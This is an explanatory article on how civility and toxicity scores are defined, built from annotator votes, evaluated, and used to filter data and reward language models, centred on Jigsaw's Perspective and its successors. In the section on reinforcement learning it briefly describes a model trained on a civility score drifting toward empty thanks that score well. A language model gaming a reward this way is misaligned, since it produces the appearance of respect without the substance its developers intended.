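# Civility Scores: How They Are Built, What They Measure, and How They Are Used to Steer Language Models

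## What civility means and what a score is supposed to capture

A civility score is a number that estimates how rude or respectful a comment or conversation is. It usually comes from a classifier, a program that learns from hand-labelled examples how to label new text. Publishers and platforms adopted these scores to moderate online discussion. The best known come from Perspective, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and plans to close on 31 December 2026. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, later used the scores to clean the text a model learns from, guide what it writes, and reward it during training for replies that score well. All of these uses assume that the score measures something worth having, and scholars disagreed about what that is long before scoring was automated.

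Suppose a shopkeeper posts figures on a town forum to show that closing the high street to cars has ruined trade. One neighbour replies: "Thank you so much for sharing. It must all look very simple from behind a till. Might you leave the numbers to people who understand them?" Another writes: "This is a damn bad argument. You counted the shops that closed and missed the ones that opened. If you can show me both numbers, I'll change my mind."

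The first neighbour is polite, in the sense that he follows the conventions of courteous wording, but he is also contemptuous. The second swears, but he treats her view as one that counts. He has read her figures, found the gap in them and told her what would persuade him. Civility, in the sense that matters for these scores, means treating the other participants in a discussion as owed respect, even during disagreement. By that standard, only the second reply is civil. Arizona State University's *Civility*, a teaching page on civic virtues, likewise calls civility deeper than politeness.

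Toxicity is a different concept. Under Perspective's definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the discussion. This definition both describes the comment and predicts how readers will react. The sneer may well fit, since it gives the shopkeeper good reason to log off. The swearing may fit too, if enough readers dislike swearing. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how toxic a text is likely to seem to the people who judge it.

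Neither neighbour has used hate speech, which expresses hatred of a group or aims to humiliate its members. Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* treats hate speech as one kind of intolerance, a wider class that includes any speech denying some people equal standing. Her example is the claim that people on welfare should not have the vote. A third neighbour could make that claim politely and without expressing hatred, and it would still be worse than saying "damn" to a fellow citizen.

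### Bad manners or a threat to others

Many studies of online comments borrow their definition of incivility from *Online and uncivil* (Coe, Kenski and Rains, 2014), which examined the comment sections of newspaper websites. The paper defines incivility as anything in a discussion that conveys "an unnecessarily disrespectful tone" toward the forum, the people in it or its topics. Someone applying this definition has to decide whether the disrespect served a purpose, and people who disagree about the issue under discussion will tend to disagree about that as well. The definition covers a sneer at a shopkeeper even when no single word is rude, because it concerns tone. Whether it covers swearing depends on whether the reader finds a word like "damn" gratuitous.

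Ten years earlier, Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, had argued against reducing civility to manners. A driver who cuts someone off on the highway is rude, she wrote, but does no lasting harm to the common good, and the same is true of much name-calling. She used the word incivility only for disrespect toward the collective traditions of democracy, by which she meant behaviour that threatens democracy, denies people their personal freedoms or stereotypes social groups. The printed article has "civility" in this definition, which must be a slip. The Engaging News Project, a research group that studies online news, quotes the sentence as a definition of incivility.

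Papacharissi turned this into three yes-or-no questions. Does the writer voice a threat to democracy, such as a proposal to overthrow a democratic government by force? Does the writer assign a stereotype? Does the writer threaten other people's rights? A yes to any of them made a message uncivil. A separate list covered forms of impoliteness such as name-calling, aspersions, words for lying, hyperbole and vulgarity. It also allowed for sarcasm and typing in capitals. Two trained coders read 268 messages from political newsgroups, which were early internet discussion boards. They marked 38 (14.2 per cent) as uncivil, 59 (22 per cent) as impolite, and 80 as at least one of the two.

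Those totals put 17 messages in both groups, so 21 of the 38 uncivil messages, which Papacharissi counted as a danger to democratic talk, had none of the listed marks of bad manners. The sample is small and the coding questions were broad. Labelling an opponent a "liberal" could count as a stereotype, and so as uncivil, while "crackpot" was only impolite. Two-thirds of the uncivil attacks were aimed at politicians, ethnic groups and others who were not taking part, so a forum could score badly on her measure even if its members treated each other decently.

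Rossini accepts the division but changes the labels. She uses incivility for matters of tone and intolerance for the more serious kind, which is a matter of substance. Her test for incivility is whether one could delete the offending feature, such as a vulgar word or an insult, and leave the point intact. The swearing neighbour's reply is uncivil by this test because its point survives without the swearing. The claim about welfare and voting is intolerant because the offending part is the claim itself. The sneer is harder for her to classify because the contempt runs through the whole reply. When she compared comments on news websites with those on a news organisation's Facebook page, incivility was associated with reasoned opinions and disagreement. Intolerance appeared in threads where everyone agreed, was often about minorities, and tended to go unanswered.

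Rossini and Vaccari (2025), in *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, built an experiment on the same separation. With participants in Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, they independently varied the type of intolerance (discrimination, hateful speech or violent threats) and the tone ("civil" or "uncivil"). A civil-toned threat makes sense only if civility means tone rather than respect, so readers of this literature have to check which meaning an author intends. Perspective's terms "rude" and "disrespectful" are closer to Coe and colleagues' definition of incivility than to Papacharissi's, so "incivility" is best reserved for an unnecessarily disrespectful tone, and "intolerance" for what Rossini and Papacharissi fear more.

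### Whether civility is worth pursuing

Teresa Bejan, a political theorist at Oxford and the author of *Mere Civility*, defends a deliberately modest version of civility. In a 2022 interview with the online journal *Public Discourse*, she described it as a low standard that people meet grudgingly so that their quarrels stay verbal. She argues that it does not depend on shared values, and that people need it most when they differ in religion or politics but must still share a society. Her model is Roger Williams, the radical Puritan who founded Rhode Island and hoped to convert his neighbours rather than leave them alone. She worries about the alternative, "civil silence", in which everybody keeps their differences to themselves.

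In *Ethics in Conversation*, Messina (2022) argues that this bar is too low, because people discussing matters of public significance have a reason, which other reasons can override, to say only things that engage rationally with what others have contributed. The swearing neighbour meets that standard, but the courteous one does not, since he or she would rather the shopkeeper stopped contributing.

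Critics of civility worry more about who sets the standard than about how strict it is. Gina Masullo, a communication scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, told the science magazine Undark that civility as an end goal tends to privilege those in power, who get to define what is appropriate, and that policing it can discourage robust debate. Rossini points to protest movements that the powerful avoid answering by dismissing them as uncivil. An essay on the Blog of the APA, the American Philosophical Association's site, describes how defenders of slavery in the United States dismissed abolitionist speech as offensive and uncivil, and how opponents of the civil rights movement a century later used "law and order" against peaceful protesters. In such cases the angry side had the better cause, and demanding a softer tone let its opponents ignore that cause.

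The philosopher Amy Olberding, in *20 Theses Regarding Civility*, replies that people can express anger civilly, and that a civil rebuke can be pointed and still let its target save face and correct course. William Keith and Robert Danisch, whose book *Beyond Civility* the APA essay discusses, go further. Their "strong civility" includes confrontation, protest and civil disobedience, as long as these engage with a difference. They call it "pseudocivility" when people invoke good manners to avoid engaging with that difference. On this view, the slaveholders' complaint was an abuse of civility, so it is not an argument against civility itself.

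The APA essay questions whether people can maintain such distinctions in a real quarrel. It argues that "civility" has so many meanings that each side can pick one that makes its opponents uncivil, and that a vocabulary in which one act is both strongly civil and weakly uncivil will probably never catch on outside universities. Bejan partly agrees, granting that judgements of civility are always partial and that the civil person always claims some superiority over the uncivil one. As a remedy, she argues that civility requires us first of all to tolerate other people's incivility and to stop accusing them of it.

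The dispute is partly about whether rudeness in fact drives people out of discussions. Papacharissi cites earlier research on an Indian newsgroup, soc.culture.india, where abusive exchanges often intimidated people or deterred them from joining. Rossini's review of the literature found that incivility attracts people who enjoy a heated debate and deters those who avoid conflict. Coe and colleagues report that uncivil commenters were no less likely than civil ones to back their claims with evidence. This gives the critics some support, but a study of comments can only examine the people who wrote them, and the defenders are concerned about those who read the thread and left without commenting.

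Bejan's defence of civility gives less support to civility scores than one might expect, because she recommends a discipline that speakers impose on themselves. Platforms that moderate with a score charge others with incivility millions of times a day, which is roughly what she asks people not to do. This objection is weaker when a developer applies the score to a language model's own replies, because no angry citizen loses a hearing when a chatbot moderates its tone. It still has some force, because somebody has to decide which replies count as respectful.

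### From a concept to a measuring instrument

In 2018 the owner of the Red Hen restaurant asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders, then the White House press secretary, to leave in the middle of her meal. Several of the staff were LGBTQ and were distressed at serving her. The owner took Sanders aside, explained her reasons and offered to waive the bill. Commentators on both sides assumed this was uncivil and argued about whether it was justified. The APA essay considers the episode under several definitions of civility. If civility means obeying the law, the owner was entirely civil. If it means politeness, she was civil in some respects and not in others. Keith and Danisch judge her civil. Anyone who gave the episode a civility score would have to explain which definition the score was based on.

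The everyday concept of civility is loose, so researchers first narrow it to a construct, a version with stated boundaries and rulings on the hard cases. They then choose indicators, the observable signs they will use to infer the construct, and turn them into written instructions. Coders apply the instructions to a sample of texts, and the researchers check whether different coders agree. Older studies use the coders and their codebook as the measuring instrument, while newer ones train a classifier on the coders' labels and use it to code further texts.

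*Patterns of Incivility on U.S. Congress Members' Social Media Accounts* (2022) starts from Coe and colleagues' one-sentence definition of incivility and ends with a program that labelled 49.5 million comments on posts by 525 members of Congress. The program labelled about 23 per cent of the comments uncivil. Comparing this figure with Papacharissi's 14 per cent doesn't show that the internet has grown ruder, because the two studies covered different venues and counted different things.

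Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the concept its makers say it measures. Agreement among coders does not establish it. Two people counting words in capital letters would agree almost perfectly, but their counts would be a poor measure of respect. Validity can also be lost at any step. The definition may leave out contempt. The indicators may cover only what is easy to spot, and Masullo notes that profanity is the easiest sign to search for although only a small percentage of potentially uncivil language contains any. The classifier may then detect the swearing and miss the rest of what the coders noticed. Libby Hemphill, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Undark about white supremacists who get past moderation by avoiding profanity and direct attacks, as one would expect if the instrument relied on the easy signs.

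One part of civility, its outward display, suits measurement well. Cheshire Calhoun, a philosopher whom the APA essay quotes, holds that civility always involves a display of respect, tolerance or considerateness, whatever the speaker privately feels. Coders can judge from the text whether the swearing neighbour's reply treats the shopkeeper's argument as worth answering, though no score could establish whether he privately respects her.

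### The working vocabulary

A classifier for incivility usually gives each text a score, and its users choose a threshold above which a text counts as uncivil. A comment that scores 0.72 counts as uncivil at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. A higher threshold flags fewer texts and misses more uncivil comments, but its flags are usually more reliable.

Precision and recall measure that trade-off, and Papacharissi's counts provide an example. Suppose a moderator flags every impolite message in her sample in the hope of catching the uncivil ones. He flags 59 messages, of which 17 are uncivil, so his precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 17/59, or 0.29. The sample contains 38 uncivil messages, so his recall, the share of them that he caught, is 17/38, or 0.45. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.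 Here it is 0.35. Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, is a poor measure when incivility is rare. The moderator is right about 205 of the 268 messages, or 76 per cent, but one who flagged nothing would be right about 230, or 86 per cent.

Rarity distorts agreement between coders in the same way, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Papacharissi reported a different index, which was 0.91 for incivility. For a yes-or-no judgement, that corresponds to two coders agreeing on about 91.4 per cent of messages. But if each coder marks 14.2 per cent of messages as uncivil, they would agree on about 75.7 per cent by chance, mostly because both would mark a message as civil. Kappa is then (0.914 − 0.757) / (1 − 0.757),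 or about 0.65. That is still respectable agreement, but weaker than a reader might assume from 0.91.

A language model learns from large amounts of text which words are likely in which contexts, and a chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for one task. The Congress study fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to classify text as uncivil or not.

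In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own replies instead of copying examples. A procedure gives each reply a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that replies with high rewards become more likely. If the reward is a civility score, the model moves toward whatever scores as civil, which may include a lot of empty thanks. Developers therefore often subtract a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the original model's.

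Suppose the original model opens half its replies with "I disagree", which score 0.74 on average, and half with "I see your point", which score 0.86, for an overall average of 0.80. Training it to use the second opening 90 per cent of the time would raise the average to about 0.85. The KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the developers weight it at 0.2, the deduction is 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 gain in score. With these numbers, the best compromise is to open with "I see your point" about 65 per cent of the time.

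## How a comment is turned into a score

Suppose the swearing neighbour posts his reply to the shopkeeper ("This is a damn bad argument...") on a newspaper site that uses Perspective. The site sends the text to Jigsaw's servers and receives a toxicity score about a tenth of a second later. The classifier learned to score comments from examples that people had judged, so its scores depend on which comments they judged and what question they were asked.

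### Collecting comments and votes

Perspective grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) gathered 63 million comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and one another. Annotators found personal attacks in only 0.9 per cent of a random sample of 37,611, which was too few to train a classifier well. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking the five comments around each block. Of these, 16.9 per cent were attacks. The combined set was much better for training than a random sample, but it no longer resembled ordinary conversation on Wikipedia.

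The researchers asked annotators on Crowdflower, a site that distributes small tasks to online workers, whether each comment contained "a personal attack or harassment". Annotators could tick separate boxes for attacks on the recipient, attacks on a third party and attacks that the writer was only quoting. The researchers had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible way to get consistent answers, but the wording that produces the most agreement may not be the closest to the concept being measured.

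Annotators had to pass a ten-question test. The researchers then mixed more test questions into the real work and dropped anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 70 per cent. At least ten people judged each comment, and they still often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement like Cohen's kappa but allows different people to judge different comments, was 0.45.

Jigsaw's later collections asked about toxicity rather than personal attacks. The best known is Civil Comments, which holds about 2 million news comments from a commenting platform that has since closed, according to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a set for testing classifiers. Most comments went to between three and ten raters from a pool of almost 9,000, according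 to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. With only three raters, the share who call a comment toxic can take just four values (none, a third, two-thirds or all), so these labels are much coarser than those from ten raters.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer version of Perspective trained on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. The texts were comments that Perspective's customers had sent in for scoring, except where a customer had switched storage off, so the mix of examples depended on what customers chose to send. Jigsaw translated the comments into several languages, and human annotators labelled them for toxicity.

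### From votes to a number

If ten annotators read the swearing neighbour's reply and six call it toxic, there are two ways to turn their votes into a label. A majority label is 1, for toxic, because more than half called it toxic. A fraction label is 0.6, which also reflects the four who disagreed. The table shows both labels for three comments with invented votes. The last two columns are based on the assumption that a classifier has learned to return the fraction exactly.

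| Comment | Votes for "toxic" | Majority label | Fraction label | Toxic at a threshold of 0.5? | Toxic at a threshold of 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The courteous sneer | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0.4 | No | No |
| The swearing reply | 6 of 10 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| "You are an idiot" | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The swearing reply and the flat insult get the same majority label. Their fraction labels differ, and the threshold determines whether the two comments are handled differently. The swearing reply goes to a moderator at a threshold of 0.5 but appears on the site at 0.7, even though the annotators' votes are the same. With these votes, no threshold would flag the sneer without also flagging the swearing reply, because the classifier can only reproduce the order in which its annotators ranked them.

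Training penalises wrong predictions. If the label is y and the classifier predicts p, the penalty (called cross-entropy) is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. For the swearing reply with its fraction label of 0.6, the penalty is 0.98 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.67 for a prediction of 0.6, which is the lowest possible. With the majority label of 1, the penalties for the same predictions are 0.11 and 0.51, so training pushes the prediction towards 1. A classifier trained on fractions therefore estimates what share of annotators would object, while one trained on majorities estimates how likely it is that most of them would.

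Wulczyn and colleagues trained models on both majority verdicts and vote fractions, and found that fractions worked better, even for predicting the majority's verdict. In their best model, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment, rose from 95.9 to 96.6 per cent. The correlation between the ranking of comments by score and their ranking by share of votes rose more, from 0.59 to 0.68. Disagreement among annotators seems to carry information that is lost when only the majority verdict is kept.

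Their classifier learned which short runs of characters tended to occur in attacks, without using grammar. This helps with misspelt insults because a misspelling usually leaves most of the runs intact. Lees and colleagues built a model that also works below the level of words. It reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, and learns how to group them into blocks of up to four.

Jigsaw trained the model in two stages. It first hid 15 per cent of each text, in stretches averaging 20 bytes, and trained the model to restore the missing text. Half of this material came from web pages and half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Jigsaw then trained the model on the 38 million labelled records to predict a toxicity value. It put the model into service for ten new languages in December 2021 and, for the time being, kept the older models for English and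 the other existing languages.

Besides toxicity, Perspective offers scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 languages for the service. A newspaper that objects to insults but not swearing could use the insult score and ignore the profanity score. Researchers seem to make such choices rarely. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, and describes a habit of keeping only the toxicity score and applying a convenient threshold, often 0.7 and often unreported.

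### Four choices behind the score

Perspective scores a text without the conversation around it. "It must all look very simple from behind a till" is a sneer because the writer is addressing a shopkeeper who has just presented figures. Read alone, it might pass for a remark about self-service checkouts. According to Google's technical reference, the request format allowed for context, but Hartmann and colleagues describe a service that treats toxicity as a property of isolated text, so the same words get the same score regardless of who says them to whom.

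Wulczyn and colleagues left out the discussion and the author's history so that anyone could test the classifier by typing in examples, and so that it would work on sites other than Wikipedia. As a result, the same words get the same score whether they are a joke between friends or an insult between strangers. The service also scores only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit that has no such justification and that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits. Rudeness after the first eighty or ninety words therefore doesn't affect the score.

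A second choice is how to define toxicity. The public definition, which the classifier's users read, requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues compared this with the part of the annotation scheme that Jigsaw published and found that the annotators whose labels trained the classifier could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. If an annotator thinks "damn" is rude but can't imagine anyone leaving over it, the swearing reply is toxic under the annotation scheme but not under the public definition. The same could be true of a courteous but harrowing description of a road accident, which might drive readers off without being rude to anybody.

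The stricter rule has its own problem, because it includes a claim about behaviour. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds. Evidently, toxic posts keep some readers on the site longer. Others may still leave because of them, but "likely to make people leave" is a poor description of a fixed property of a text.

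Jigsaw also rescaled the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic and half were not. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the rescaled score reflects the model's confidence under an assumed even split and does not correspond to how many annotators would agree. According to a passage of Perspective's documentation that a user quoted on the code-sharing site GitHub, however, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. That interpretation would be right for a classifier that returned the fraction label.

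The same score can correspond to very different probabilities on different sites. Suppose a score of 0.8 is the probability that a comment is toxic when it comes from a collection that is half toxic and half harmless, so the odds are 4 to 1. Now take a forum where the toxic and harmless comments resemble those in the collection, but only 1 comment in 100 is toxic, which is about the rate of personal attacks in the random Wikipedia sample. There the odds become 4 to 99, and the same comment has a probability of about 0.04 of being toxic. This adjustment doesn't change the order of the comments, so moderators can still read the highest-scoring ones first. But a threshold that works on one site may flag mostly harmless comments on another, and the only way to find out is to check a sample of the flagged comments by hand.

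Jigsaw retrained its models without numbering the versions. Retraining is reasonable because slurs and coded insults change, and a classifier from 2017 would miss the newer ones. But users could not request the old model, and Jigsaw announced changes only in an online group, where it admitted it could not announce every update. A researcher who scored the same comment in different years might get different scores without knowing why, and this drift has altered published results.

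Hartmann and colleagues argue for a publicly governed replacement for Perspective, which they conclude was never fit for the central role it acquired. They acknowledge that its faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw documented so much. Jigsaw says in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* that it publicly shared its evaluations, training data and benchmarks. Few sellers of competing tools have given critics as much information.

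### Scores for good qualities

A low toxicity score means only that a comment is unlikely to offend. "The council meets at seven" would get a low score, although it shows no particular respect for anyone. To score respect or courtesy directly, researchers need people to label those qualities.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2013) made an early attempt to score politeness, described in *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*. They collected requests that Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had made of one another. Requests are useful for studying politeness because asking a favour imposes on someone, and people use courteous wording to soften the imposition. Five annotators rated each of more than 10,000 requests on a slider from very impolite to very polite.

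Some people rate everything generously, so the researchers standardised the ratings by subtracting each annotator's average and dividing by how much that person's ratings typically varied. If someone's ratings average 60 and typically vary by 10, a rating of 75 becomes 1.5. Each request's politeness score was the average of its five standardised ratings. The researchers trained the classifier only on the most polite and least polite quarters of the requests. Leaving out the middle half makes the task more clear-cut than in real life, where most requests are middling.

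The classifier used both the words in a request and a list of cues taken from linguistic theories of politeness. Thanks, greetings, apologies, compliments and hedging signalled politeness. "Could you" was politer than "can you". "Please" sounded polite in the middle of a sentence but more like an order at the beginning. Blunt openings such as "Why did you" signalled impoliteness. With these cues, the classifier was nearly as accurate as human judges.

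Because the cues are explicit, we can see that such a score would miss a politely worded sneer. The neighbour who sneers at the shopkeeper opens with thanks and phrases his demand as a question, so he would probably get credit for both. The swearing neighbour would probably score lower for thanking nobody and opening with a blunt verdict.

Jigsaw later added scores for qualities that might help people talk across their differences, including respect, compassion, curiosity, reasoning and nuance. It calls these bridging attributes. The Ben's Bites news digest entry *Google's Jigsaw expands Perspective API*, which relays a TIME headline, gives the total as seven. Conversation AI, Jigsaw's public code collection for this line of work, contains a matching benchmark of comments that people annotated for "attributes that correlate with prosocial or antisocial outcomes in online conversation".

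A bridging score is separate from the toxicity score, and a comment can score high on both. The swearing reply could reasonably score high on reasoning, because it identifies a gap in the shopkeeper's figures, and fairly high on toxicity. A site that ranked comments by reasoning would then put it near the top, while a site that filtered by toxicity might hide it. Bridging attributes are therefore better suited than toxicity to measuring civility. But a classifier still predicts them from each text in isolation, and it might mistake "Have you considered learning to count?" for curiosity.

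### Fixed categories and written policies

Perspective's users have several replacements. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the most used open one is Detoxify, which the company Unitary released in 2020. Anyone can download it and keep the same copy indefinitely, which removes the problem of silent retraining. But Unitary trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw had organised, so it inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. According to its documentation, it is likely to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

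A moderation endpoint is a classifier that a company runs on its own servers and developers use over the internet, much as they use Perspective. OpenAI's is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories of harmful content. By default, developers request the latest model by a general name, and OpenAI can change which model that name refers to. A newspaper that moved from Perspective to this service would swap one company's definitions and update schedule for another's.

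Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models trained to check text against a written policy. The user supplies the definition by writing the policy in ordinary prose and sending it with the text. A newspaper could instruct the model to flag remarks that belittle another commenter's competence and to ignore swearing. In principle, the model would then flag the sneer but not the swearing reply. A classifier like Perspective would need thousands of new labels to learn the same distinction.

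This flexibility shifts the difficulty to whoever writes the policy. Two newspapers can use the same guard model with differently worded policies and get scores that should not be compared. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people track versions of these instructions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. They judge that no available classifier has both a clear definition of what it measures and results that others can reproduce later.

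### A language model with a rubric

A general-purpose language model can do the same job if it gets sufficiently detailed instructions. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries, written between 2017 and 2022. The model saw only the text, in its original language, with no information about the politician, party or country. The researchers wanted to keep a party's reputation from influencing the scores. They published their instructions in full, and the scale looks like this:

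| Score | Label | What it covers | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Civil | Criticism, however strong, of policies, decisions or performance, without insult or contempt | "The policy failed" |
| 1 | Mildly uncivil | Sarcasm, mockery, condescension, or swearing for emphasis | "what a surprise", "this is crap" |
| 2 | Very uncivil | A direct attack on a person, party, institution or group | "The minister is incompetent", "liar" |
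| 3 | Extremely uncivil | Dehumanising language, threats, calls for violence or for expelling a whole group | "vermin", "they should be killed" |

Ten decision rules deal with awkward cases. The worst phrase in a tweet sets its score, so an otherwise courteous message containing one insult gets a 2. Swearing always scores at least 1, and at least 2 if it is aimed at someone. A politician who quotes abuse to condemn it usually gets 0, because the rubric concerns the author's own stance. When a tweet could fit either of two scores, the model should give the lower one.

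In the high-street quarrel, the rubric gives the swearing reply a 1 because "damn" is there for emphasis and attacks nobody. The sneer also gets a 1, for being condescending. It arguably deserves a 2 because it sarcastically calls the shopkeeper incompetent, but a model in real doubt is supposed to choose 1. The scale may well give both neighbours the same score, which is slightly better than ranking the sneer as more civil.

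Under the rubric, the model must also disregard whether a claim is true, so "liar" scores 2 even if the minister lied. This removes the need to judge whether the disrespect was necessary, which Coe and colleagues' definition requires. It makes the coding more consistent, but a party that accurately accuses a corrupt government of corruption will look uncivil. Rossini would class calling for the expulsion of a whole group as intolerance rather than incivility, but here it falls at the top of the same scale. Törnberg and Chueri say that their concept does not cover hate speech as such, yet explicit hate speech scores 3.

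To check the model, four trained coders scored 1,195 tweets without seeing its scores. The researchers made the sample deliberately hard by drawing three-quarters of it from tweets the model had scored 1 or 2, on either side of the line between mild and severe incivility. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores, so confusing a 0 with a 3 counts nine times as much as confusing a 0 with a 1.

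On this sample, kappa between the model and the human coders was 0.74, or 0.80 when reweighted to match the full set of tweets, where most cases are easy. Kappa between two of the human coders was 0.77 on the 197 tweets that both had read. The reweighted figure was similar for most groups of languages, including English at 0.76, but fell to 0.63 for Greek, based on only 46 tweets. The human coders worked from a codebook with the same four-point scale, so these figures show that GPT-4.1 applied the scheme about as consistently as people did, but they don't show that the scheme is valid.

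For their main results, Törnberg and Chueri counted a tweet as severely uncivil if it scored 2 or more. At this threshold, the model's precision was 0.84 and its recall 0.65, so it missed about a third of the tweets that human coders considered severe. The headline figure depended heavily on the threshold, since about 5 per cent of the tweets scored at least 2 but 22 per cent scored at least 1.

Companies also withdraw language models, so the researchers released the human-coded sample and a free classifier that others can download and keep. They had trained the classifier first on GPT-4.1's labels and then on human ones. It rated 8 per cent of the tweets severely uncivil, compared with GPT-4.1's 5 per cent, but reproduced the main trend, a rise in severe incivility over the period. Two instruments built from the same rubric can thus show the same trend even when one gives a rate of incivility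 more than 50 per cent higher than the other.

### The closure of Perspective

In 2021 Jigsaw reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's closure notice, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, says that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Perspective stopped taking new applications after February 2026 and will close at the end of the year. Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool, though it says that tools inspired by Perspective are available.

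Losing the service is an inconvenience for a newspaper but a worse problem for researchers. Nobody outside Jigsaw has the models, so nobody will be able to repeat a measurement once the servers are off. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues found, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. To save what they could, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through the service between May and August 2026 and published the scores. The archive covers 5.9 million texts, including nearly 2 million from Civil Comments and about 159,000 from the Wikipedia project. Each record has an identifier, a date and scores for toxicity and five related attributes, but not the text itself, which users have to fetch from the original dataset if it still exists.

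The archive gives future classifiers a fixed baseline for comparison. Each record has a date but no version number, and the archive can't be used to recover what earlier versions of Perspective would have returned. Researchers in 2027 will be able to look up the toxicity scores Perspective gave old Wikipedia comments in the summer of 2026, but not its scores for bridging attributes such as respect.

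## How a whole conversation is scored

Perspective and most of its successors score one comment at a time, but people who run a forum often want to know how a whole discussion went. Suppose the argument about the high street draws five more comments, and three of them are insults. The obvious measures are the number of uncivil comments (3) and their share (60 per cent). Both leave out information that most readers would notice.

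### What counts and averages leave out

A count of uncivil comments doesn't account for the civil ones. Three insults make a thread of five comments ugly but hardly register in a thread of two hundred, yet the count is 3 in both cases. The share of comments that are uncivil corrects for this but doesn't reflect length, so a thread consisting of a single insult scores the same as a thread of fifty insults. Averaging the toxicity scores mixes up how bad the comments are with how many are bad. Four harmless comments at 0.1 and a threat at 0.9 average 0.26, and so do five slightly irritable comments at 0.26 each.

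None of these measures depends on who wrote the comments, so they can't distinguish three neighbours who each insult the shopkeeper from one who insults her three times. In the first case the hostility has spread, while in the second one person may just be having a bad day. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2024), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, proposed a score that separates these cases. They wanted to know what happens after someone replies to hate speech, for instance with counterspeech, which challenges the hateful speech instead of removing it. In one exchange they quote, a user defends feminists against a hateful comment and gets a worse insult in return. Even a well-meant, well-argued reply can be followed by more abuse, so they judged each reply by the comments that came after it.

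### The conversation incivility score

The score starts by labelling every comment after the reply as civil or uncivil. It then takes the square root of each user's number of uncivil comments and adds these up to get U. The same sum for civil comments is C. The conversation incivility score is

S = αU − (1 − α)C

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily uncivil comments weigh against civil ones. Higher scores mean more incivility, and a reply that nobody answers gets 0. Yu, Blanco and Hong set α at 0.8. The table applies the formula to the five comments on the town forum, assuming that one further user wrote both of the civil ones.

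| | Three users write one insult each | One user writes all three insults |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that are uncivil | 60% | 60% |
| U | √1 + √1 + √1 = 3 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| C | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| S | 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1.41 ≈ 2.12 | 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.41 ≈ 1.10 |

The square root makes each further comment by the same person count for less. Someone's first insult adds 1 to U, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, so one person would have to write nine insults to match three people who write one each. The reasoning is that a reply is more divisive if it draws in many hostile people than if it starts a feud between two. That is sensible for judging the climate of a forum, but less so if the nine insults are a campaign against one person, to whom the later insults probably matter as much as the first.

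Choosing α means judging how much courtesy makes up for an insult. At 0.8, four civil comments cancel out one insult if each comes from a different person. If the shopkeeper writes all the civil comments herself, she needs sixteen, because 0.2 × √16 = 0.8. Yu, Blanco and Hong suggest that each platform choose a value to suit its tolerance for incivility, and don't claim that 0.8 is the best one.

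They also tried four other functions that flatten out like the square root, including the logarithm and the cube root. The resulting scores ranked conversations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. They concluded that the choice of function is not critical. But the conversations in their data averaged only 2.36 comments, so few people can have written more than once or twice. When everybody writes once, all these functions produce the same ranking. The choice could matter more on a forum with long feuds.

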